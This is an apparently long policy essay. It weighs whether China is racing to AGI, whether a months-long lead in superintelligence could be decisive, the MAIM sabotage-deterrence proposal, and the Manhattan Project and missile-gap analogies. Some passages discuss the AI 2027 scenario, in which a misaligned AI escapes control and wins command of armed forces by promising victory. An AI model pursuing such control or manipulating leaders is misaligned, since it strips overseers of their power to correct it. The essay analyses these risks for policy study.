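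A country could fail one of these tests and still be racing. The United States, for example, has no central project either, but its companies compete to build AGI with private money. But a country that fails all four is hard to describe as racing.

In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published the fullest statement of both sides, a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. They argue about policymakers, companies, investors and chips, but not about whether China could win. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won, most clearly on government policy, and named two developments that might change its verdict, a radical centralization of resources and a change of tone in public statements. Many of the debate's figures are now well out of date, but those two conditions are still useful.

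### The government's stated goals

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the country's main AI policy in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+. The policy is mostly a plan to get the whole economy to use AI. According to SESEC, a European standards project in China, it aims for more than 70% adoption of new applications such as AI agents and smart devices by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. China could meet both adoption targets with AI far short of superintelligence.

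The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, guides Chinese policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. At most one of those mentions refers to AGI, in a passage about exploring ways to develop it. The government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, infers that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile long-term goal but not a pressing one.

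Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the broader case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and expect today's methods to fall short of it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and may not want it in the form Silicon Valley describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

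Beijing would have plenty of reason to want AI in factories and hospitals even if it had no interest in superintelligence, because of its problems at home. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) lists a population that has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment of 19% and weak domestic demand, and connects the aging population to China's enthusiasm for robots.

### One phrase with two translations

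Much of the argument about Beijing's goals depends on how to translate the phrase 通用人工智能. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". A translator can therefore write "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which suggests a machine as capable as a person, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe a chatbot that writes both poems and code. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo took a passage of the Five-Year Plan to mean AGI. Costigan preferred "general-purpose AI" for the same passage, because the Chinese phrase refers to the range of uses, while American definitions of AGI usually emphasize humanlike intelligence.

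The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the phrase in the spring of 2023. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI, because AGI was then almost the only thing anyone in the field was talking about. The Skeptic replies that a few months later an article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialized AI. The industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that planned data centers with just 1,024 chips. American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size.

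Some state-backed researchers are clearly aiming for human-level AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020, with support from the city of Beijing and the science ministry, to do basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. But this is one institute, and later local programs paired such research with uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

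Even the stronger translation would not show that Beijing is aiming for superintelligence. Chinese speakers can distinguish AGI from superintelligence when they want to. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did so in September 2025, when he called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

### The case that AGI is central

Wu's remark is cited in the most detailed argument that Beijing is pursuing AGI, Johnson (2025), *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Johnson argues that the party wants both adoption and AGI, and that each helps the other. On this account, adoption brings economic growth and public support, while advanced research gives China control over the core technology and could eventually lead to AGI. Johnson finds this idea in the national AI plan of 2017, in city and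 provincial programs from 2020 onward, and finally in AI+.

In 2018, Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the uncharted areas of AI research. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson interprets the second speech as tacitly endorsing the idea that China could achieve AGI.

The official account of that meeting supports the other side at least as much. The full title of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) includes a call to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Business Recorder quotes Xi telling colleagues to "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts" in innovation, industry and applications. Xi plainly wants China to catch up and do well in AI, but neither speech mentions AGI in the passages Johnson quotes.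 Johnson acknowledges this about the 2018 speech but argues that its program presupposed AGI.

AI+ raises the same difficulty. Johnson concludes that the State Council made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernization, but the AI+ targets are for wider use of agents and devices. If that counts as AGI, China is pursuing AGI, but this kind of AGI has little to do with the takeover scenarios. None of the official passages Johnson quotes sets superintelligence as a goal.

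Johnson is right that a plan to promote AI adoption doesn't show indifference to advanced research. AI+ also supports research, data, compute and talent. A government could push AI into every industry and also fund a serious attempt at AGI, so the other three tests matter more than the wording of its plans.

### A national effort without a central project

Xi has called for a "new whole-nation system", in which the state mobilizes resources across the country for priority technologies. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 speech, Loke describes the approach as a mixture of strong state support and reliance on the market. The record since 2017 fits this description. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, an earlier AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan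 Project for AGI.

Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes that the new Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more say over technical methods, partners and budgets, even in state-funded work. Charles Sun of Yale says the government influences companies mainly through incentives and is not telling them which models to build. For example, the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when agencies compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese chips.

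In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, accepts in mid-2026 that the race to AGI can't be ignored and begins to nationalize AI research. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and most of the country's new chips go to a sealed zone beside a nuclear power plant. In reality, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were still separate competitors in the summer of 2026, and Triolo had expected more Chinese AI companies to go public, as Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) and MiniMax had. There is no public evidence that China's leader has decided to nationalize AI research.

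A secret project is possible, but it would have to take many chips from companies that are already short of them. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, and the government has promised to support open-source AI. If Beijing thought those models were an early version of a decisive weapon, it would have a good reason to stop the companies from releasing them. Chorzempa notes, however, that nothing in the plan prevents a company like Alibaba from becoming more closed.

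### Money and chips

Spending is the clearest difference between the two countries. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. In early 2025, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. The Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. Together, the two Chinese pledges come to roughly $45 billion a year, about 7% of the American figure.

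The true gap is smaller than that, because the comparison uses Chinese promises from 2025 and leaves out every other Chinese company and a $47 billion state fund for chips. But the Bank of China's money is for the whole AI industry, including robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that state banks avoid risky investments and so are unlikely to fund an attempt to build AGI.

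Low spending could mean that China doesn't want to race or that it can't. The Believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let them buy the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among small and often underused data centers. On that view, China had enough chips, but no one there was willing to bet on AGI.

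By 2026 the government was trying to fix the scattering of its data centers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that local officials had built them to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. The new plan includes a national network that sends computing work to underused sites, tighter central control over where new ones are built, and, according to Triolo, exploratory work on very large computing clusters. A country would need these measures to prepare for a race to superintelligence, but it would also need them to stop wasting scarce chips, which is Schaefer's explanation for the plan.

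China's chip shortage is partly Beijing's choice. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and wanted to build it first, would have bought every H200 it could. The limit makes more sense if Beijing expects a longer contest, in which depending on American suppliers is a bigger danger than a year of slower AI progress.

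### How urgent it seems in Beijing

Chinese officials do write about AI in the language of competition. Chorzempa points to military metaphors in the Five-Year Plan, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and finds the plan similar in this respect to the Trump administration's. In early 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". That January the army's newspaper printed a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), so at least some military writers take AGI seriously.

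But much of the urgency concerns industry. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) repeats the leadership's call to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. Yu, who runs a state think tank, adds that Chinese companies can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two model generations. If that is true, coming second means being only a few months behind. The race argument assumes that the winner may gain a decisive strategic advantage, in which case falling even a few months behind could be irreversible.

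China has also accepted delays that a racing government would probably try to avoid. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a license. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science policy, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, and one speech can't settle the question. But the party's press has published arguments against hurrying. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", a *People's Daily* commentator interviews Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about the dangers.

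### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies would do much better than their government on the first test. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI", and Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting as further evidence of Liang's commitment. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

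Brookings treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that competes mostly on efficiency, adoption and physical products. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies believe in AGI more than most people think, and called this an outlier's opinion. It looks less unusual after the events of 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up in self-improving AI, which does the research for its own successors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This goal is close to OpenBrain's strategy.

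The strength of recent Chinese models is weaker evidence about China's intentions. A 2026 article in The Wire China cites Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as evidence that foreign analysts mistook Beijing's interest in adoption for a lack of interest in the most advanced AI. The models show that Chinese laboratories are working near the frontier, but a company that only wanted to follow closely and sell more cheaply would build them too. Chorzempa says the laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect the Americans to face the hard problems of alignment and security first, and hope to build on their solutions.

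Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that many Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu is an obvious exception. But a company that automates its own research may get further than its managers expect.

The race argument may depend more on the goals of Chinese companies than on those of the Chinese state. If OpenBrain paused, a Chinese company could overtake it without any order from Beijing, as long as it had enough chips and kept working. But people who fear losing to China mostly fear its government, and a government that hasn't made superintelligence a goal is less likely to have a plan for using it. The government could still take control of the company once it saw what the company had.

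### If Beijing came to believe it

As far as anyone can tell, China's leaders do not expect superintelligence soon. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans interpret each new development as a sign that AGI is approaching, while China's leaders judge it without that assumption. They could still come to believe AGI is approaching if they see enough striking developments.

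There are signs that this has begun. In September 2026 VandeHei reported that Beijing worried far less about rogue AI than about threats to the regime, although The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers who had been preparing for some of the same dangers. In mid-November an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down. Officials who take an intelligence explosion seriously have new reasons both to want limits on AI and to fear that America will reach it alone.

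Of ChinaTalk's two conditions, the change of tone is partly met, but the centralization of resources has not visibly started. If it began, some of it could happen quickly, since the state already directs the banks and is connecting the data centers, and BloombergNEF expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. Chips would take longer. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a unified Chinese project would still be much smaller than the American companies combined, though it might rival any one of them. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

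If the US had paused in 2026, it would have been competing with Chinese companies that want AGI and are some months behind, and whose government is more interested in factories and robots. The committee in *AI 2027* does not have to decide whether to pause until Agent-4 exists. By then, Beijing's policy would depend heavily on what it had learned about such an AI, so its earlier five-year plan would be a poor guide.

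## Premises shared by pro-race essays and takeover stories

The second premise of the race argument is that the loser could lose everything. The committee in *AI 2027* fears this outcome. The best-known advocate of winning the race also believes it is possible, as do some people who want to stop anyone from winning.

### What a decisive advantage would be

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable "complete world domination". The holder must be able to overcome every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, whether or not it chooses to. The United States has had the world's most powerful armed forces for decades but has not had this advantage, because Russia could still destroy American cities. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* uses the term "DSA-AI" for AI that would provide such an advantage, to distinguish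 it from nuclear and biological weapons, which are not expected to guarantee world domination.

Most accounts of how AI could provide such an advantage begin with AI that speeds up AI research, as OpenBrain's does, so that a small lead in time may become a large lead in ability. The leader can then use its AIs to develop weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

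The comparison works for a lead of years but not for a lead of months. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of military technology, but a two-month lead would be worth only 20 months. For two months to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance 120 times as fast as normal, and factories would have to build the new weapons just as quickly.

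Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive because, in a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI that is roughly as capable as humans from AI that is far more capable. The more capable AI might be able to hack a rival's armed forces and shut them down. A cyberattack is the most plausible way for a two-month lead to matter because it requires no new factories.

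The third route is an attack on nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The race argument depends on some way of defeating deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities can refuse to be ruled by that rival.

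Losing would then be catastrophic if the winner used its power badly. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, but he fears that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police could rule permanently, with no coup or revolt to worry about. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in the United States.

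### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence could upset the balance of power and conclude that nobody should be allowed to build it alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that saw a rival about to gain an overwhelming advantage would sabotage the rival's AI project. Because every country would expect this, none would try to gain such an advantage.

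The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore argue that MAIM would work even if the victim never found out who was responsible. They think AI projects are easy targets for now because the data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

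Saboteurs would start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers if those failed. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion," Hendrycks and Khoja's term for a huge number of AIs designing their successors without human help. OpenBrain is doing roughly this by September 2027.

Critics doubt that a country could carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. An earlier RAND critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, adds that a country loses its AI program whether it gives in to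 the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even when they don't stop a project. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on defenses and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They also think a vague threshold can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

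The events of *AI 2027* are closer to the critics' view, because DeepCent's sealed zone blunts the first American cyberattacks and the committee rejects physical strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

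MAIM conflicts with Aschenbrenner's call to secure the laboratories against theft. Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to harden their projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Some measures against theft, such as limits on how fast data can leave a building, would do little to stop a saboteur. But a company that keeps Chinese intelligence out of its network makes its model harder to copy and to damage.

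### The essays and the story compared

The table sets both essays beside *AI 2027*. They mostly agree in the first four rows and part company in the last three.

| | Situational Awareness | Hendrycks and Khoja | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Superintelligence about a year after AGI | Months to years after AI takes over AI research | Five months from the announcement of AGI |
| **Could a few months' lead decide the race?** | Plausibly | Yes, if one side automates AI research first | American officials fear so |
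| **Theft** | China will steal secrets or weights unless security improves | Poor security exposes most companies to capable states | China steals Agent-2 |
| **Role of the state** | Takes charge of the American project | Spies on rival projects and threatens them | Takes a growing role in OpenBrain |
| **Alignment** | Unsolved but probably solvable | AIs designing their own successors could escape control | Fails in one ending and works in the other |
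| **Does winning first make the world safe?** | Yes, with a lead of about two years | No, the attempt invites sabotage or war | Only if the AI is aligned, and then a small committee has enormous power |
| **Is a deal possible?** | Once America is clearly winning | Yes, with the threat of sabotage behind it | Too late when the committee meets, but one follows in the slowdown ending |

These writers agree on much despite their opposite recommendations, but they didn't reach their views independently. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew the essays when they wrote their story, and all of them got the idea of a decisive strategic advantage from the same small field. Nobody has yet observed superintelligence in a war, so their agreement is evidence only of what people in that field believe about it.

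Events since 2024 are a better test, at least of the claim that the state will step in. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the essays with these events and finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than the political ones. Aschenbrenner expected a strong security response, but the US government loosened some export controls and made commercial deals. Dubach also thinks research on deceptive AI has weakened the case for the essays' optimism about safety.

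Optimism about alignment explains most of the disagreement in the last three rows. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the essays treat alignment as a difficult but "probably doable" technical problem. If so, a long lead leaves time to solve it. But a country with even a two-year lead would only be the first to build a misaligned superintelligence if alignment takes ten years.

Aschenbrenner's views are much closer to those of the worried researchers at OpenBrain than the word "race" suggests. He warns that with a lead of only two months there would be "no margin at all for safety", and that America would probably race ahead regardless. He recommends a large lead so that nobody has to make the committee's decision, but his essay offers no good answer for a country that is only two months ahead anyway. The committee is in roughly that position, and the lowest estimates of the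 American lead in 2026 are not much higher.

Aschenbrenner argues that governments will take the dangers of AI seriously only when they also see how much power is at stake, and that each will then be tempted to cheat on a treaty. He therefore thinks America should offer China a deal once China knows it has lost the race. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would let America reach that point without starting a preventive war. They say he also assumes that America could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and that America would care about safety after winning.

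### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against the shared premise in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Fearon argues that escaping nuclear deterrence would take either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them, and that AGI would probably provide neither.

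A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could lower that chance further by using decoys or by choosing among plans with a coin toss, which no AI could predict without information it would not have. Hackers might disable a rival's communications, but only temporarily, so a physical attack would have to follow. Fearon suggests isolating communications systems from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper.

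A missile defense would have to cope with large numbers of fast missiles that change course at random, and it would not stop a bomb smuggled in by truck or boat. Fearon points to Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used drones smuggled deep into Russia. The attack also supports Aschenbrenner's side, because the drones hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, much as he imagines.

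North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its small nuclear arsenal means the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon argues that this would still be true if AGI made America several times richer.

Timing is the weakest part of this case. Decoys and new launchers take years to build, and Fearon concedes, when discussing conventional missiles, that having time to adjust would help a defender. A superintelligence that appeared within months would face whatever defenses already existed. But China can start strengthening its deterrent without AGI, and a reasonable chance of hitting back is enough to deter an attacker that needs to be nearly certain of preventing retaliation.

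Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that no single weapon matters as much as the speed at which the leader could invent new ones, since a defender who countered the first might still fail against a later one. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligence altogether, but it doesn't help the committee much, because without knowing what a superintelligence could do, nobody can say that a two-month lead would be enough to conquer China.

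Fearon also argues that even if AGI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because no country could trust even its own government with that much power. The rational policy would then be to destroy all such work everywhere.

### How quickly inventions become power

Other critics accept that AI may invent remarkable things but doubt that a country could use them quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how fast people and institutions adopt it. Fearon applies similar reasoning to weapons. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers and trained units, all of which involve many people with different aims. The biggest military gains may go to the country that best reorganizes its defense industry, and reorganizing it depends more on the country's government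 than on its AI.

Dan Wang, who put the American lead at six to nine months, makes a related argument in a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang believes in AI but doesn't believe it will give one country a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that if American companies reached superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably follow closely, ending the American monopoly as happened with the atomic bomb. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the outcome would depend on which country could put AI to use across its economy. Wang thinks America needs more electricity and a stronger manufacturing base to do that, and that China might do better once compute is no longer the main limit.

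Sam Roggeveen, who quotes the passage, adds that during the Second World War it mattered a great deal who got the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

Aschenbrenner grants that there will be "many frictions" but expects robots to do the building as well as the inventing. Hacking would not require factories. Measured by test scores, Chinese companies' models have stayed within months of the leading American models, which supports Wang so far. The scores don't show what would happen after one side had fully automated its research, because people still helped to build the models tested.

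Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on caution, writing that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. This rule is sensible, but it also applies to Agent-4. A committee that won't risk national security by assuming superintelligence is weak shouldn't assume the probe results are false alarms either.

### If the advantage is real, and if it is not

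If a lead of a few months would bring decisive power, the committee is right that losing to China might be irreversible. But a misaligned Agent-4 would eventually hold that power itself, so ignoring the warning would be just as dangerous as losing the race. According to Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that officials would overlook this. They compared such thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

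A real advantage would also give every other country a reason to prevent it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by Paul Triolo, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where those companies get their best chips. Triolo also agrees with another writer that *AI 2027* makes its leaders "extremely cavalier" about the strategic balance. A more realistic China might have attacked before the committee met. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it would be hard to attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

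Making America more secure may reduce global security. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would trust American promises to use superintelligence peacefully, and they expect even America's allies to worry about a loss of control over it. Some researchers go further and argue that the race is self-defeating.

If the advantage is real but takes years to build, the committee's position is much easier. A pause of one or two months would do little harm, since neither side could use such a short lead to conquer the other. Falling two years behind would still be dangerous, so America would have good reason to protect its model weights and chip supply while it investigated Agent-4.

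If there is no such advantage, coming second would mean lost markets and perhaps a weaker position around Taiwan. Those are serious losses, but countries have recovered from worse, and avoiding them could not justify keeping a possibly hostile AI in charge of a company's research.

An AI takeover would still be possible. Fearon has no considered view on AIs that act as independent threats, and admits to having no answer if an AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. An AI that runs a country's armed forces with its leaders' permission doesn't have to defeat that country's nuclear weapons. Agent-5 gets that permission by promising victory over China, which only requires the American government to believe that such a victory is possible, whether or not it is.

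## The Manhattan Project and the missile gap as analogies

People who argue about AI often cite two American cases in which a rival's weapons program was misjudged. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, at first mainly from fear that Germany would get one. The missile gap was a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans believed in from 1957 to 1961. Supporters of a race to AGI point to the Manhattan Project as proof of what the country can do when it has to. Their critics see the same project as a warning and cite the missile gap to argue that people can fear a rival more than the facts justify.

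### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The most official call to action is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 members of the Commission, which advises Congress, voted to approve the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The project would also get a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest supply priority, which requires manufacturers to fill its orders before others.

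The recommendation does not mention safety or whether anyone could control the result. It is also vague about where the race ends. The Commission describes AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but adds that it would surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. The Manhattan Project had a clear endpoint, the test explosion in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. An AGI program could stop when its AI matched humans or keep racing until it surpassed the best of them.

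When two of the commissioners discussed the proposal a few months later, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. The comparison to the Manhattan Project suited that mood because the project is famous for succeeding, although its rival, Germany, had given up on building a bomb.

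### The German bomb

Allied scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they continued their research without ever turning it into an industrial program. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, so the two countries made opposite decisions at about the same time, and neither knew what the other had decided.

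Historians still argue about why Germany held back from building a bomb. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, mention the long speculation about Heisenberg's role. The reason hardly mattered to the Allies, who didn't know that Germany had held back. Preston (2017) describes them piecing together fragments of intelligence from many sources and wrongly assuming that Germany was trying to build a bomb.

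The British may have had better information about the German program than the Americans did. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that a Norwegian at the Vemork heavy water plant told the British where its shipments were going. By the summer of 1942 there were only two destinations, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested that the German work was still experimental. The British did not pass this on to the Americans. The article suggests the news might have prevented the atomic age, but the evidence is too weak to support that. The destinations showed only that Germany had not yet built a large program, and it could have started one the following year.

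Secrecy made the problem worse on both sides. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep the Germans from learning of it. Germany also hid its own work, so the Allies could not see how little of it there was.

Groves eventually sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing that they were nowhere near having a bomb. The following April, the month before Germany surrendered, it reached their experimental reactor at Haigerloch, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

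The Manhattan Project continued even though Germany, its rival in the race for the bomb, had given up. The United States was still fighting Japan and had already spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union after the war. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had stopped, but almost no one else did. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had spies inside the project and tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after only four years.

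The Allies may still have been right to start. They were already at war with Germany and could not rule out a German bomb, and the worst case was so appalling that even a modest chance of it could justify the project. Although this history can't show whether China is racing now, it does show that a government can race for years on a mistaken belief about its rival, and can find new reasons to continue a project of that size once the original reason has gone.

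### How the missile gap appeared and disappeared

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on August 26, 1957, and launched the Sputnik satellite on October 4. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile program had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the missile gap, describes how little evidence the agencies had. Foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union, and the West had no well-placed spies in the missile program for most of the decade. The agencies learned a good deal about test flights from radar and intercepted signals, but very little about how many missiles the Soviets had ready to fire. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this in February 1959 by boasting that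 his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

The table shows the main projections of Soviet ICBM launchers that the agencies formally approved in February 1960, and the Air Force's own figures. The actual numbers come from later analysis in an internal CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint.

| | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Agencies' projection |
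|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 by a factor of at least 35. They had seen a real missile fly and assumed the Soviets would build it in large numbers. But it was too cumbersome, and around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

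There were clues that the missile gap might not exist. In late 1958 a panel of outside experts expected the Soviets to make another 20 to 30 test flights by the following July. They had made only 15 by August, so the panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but there was no sign of them.

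The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing something. Nobody could refute this without photographs of every place a missile might be, which is why Bird and Bird call the task "proving a negative". They also note that the Air Force, the service with the most to gain from a Soviet threat, gave the highest estimates. In 1960 it expected about 200 launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50.

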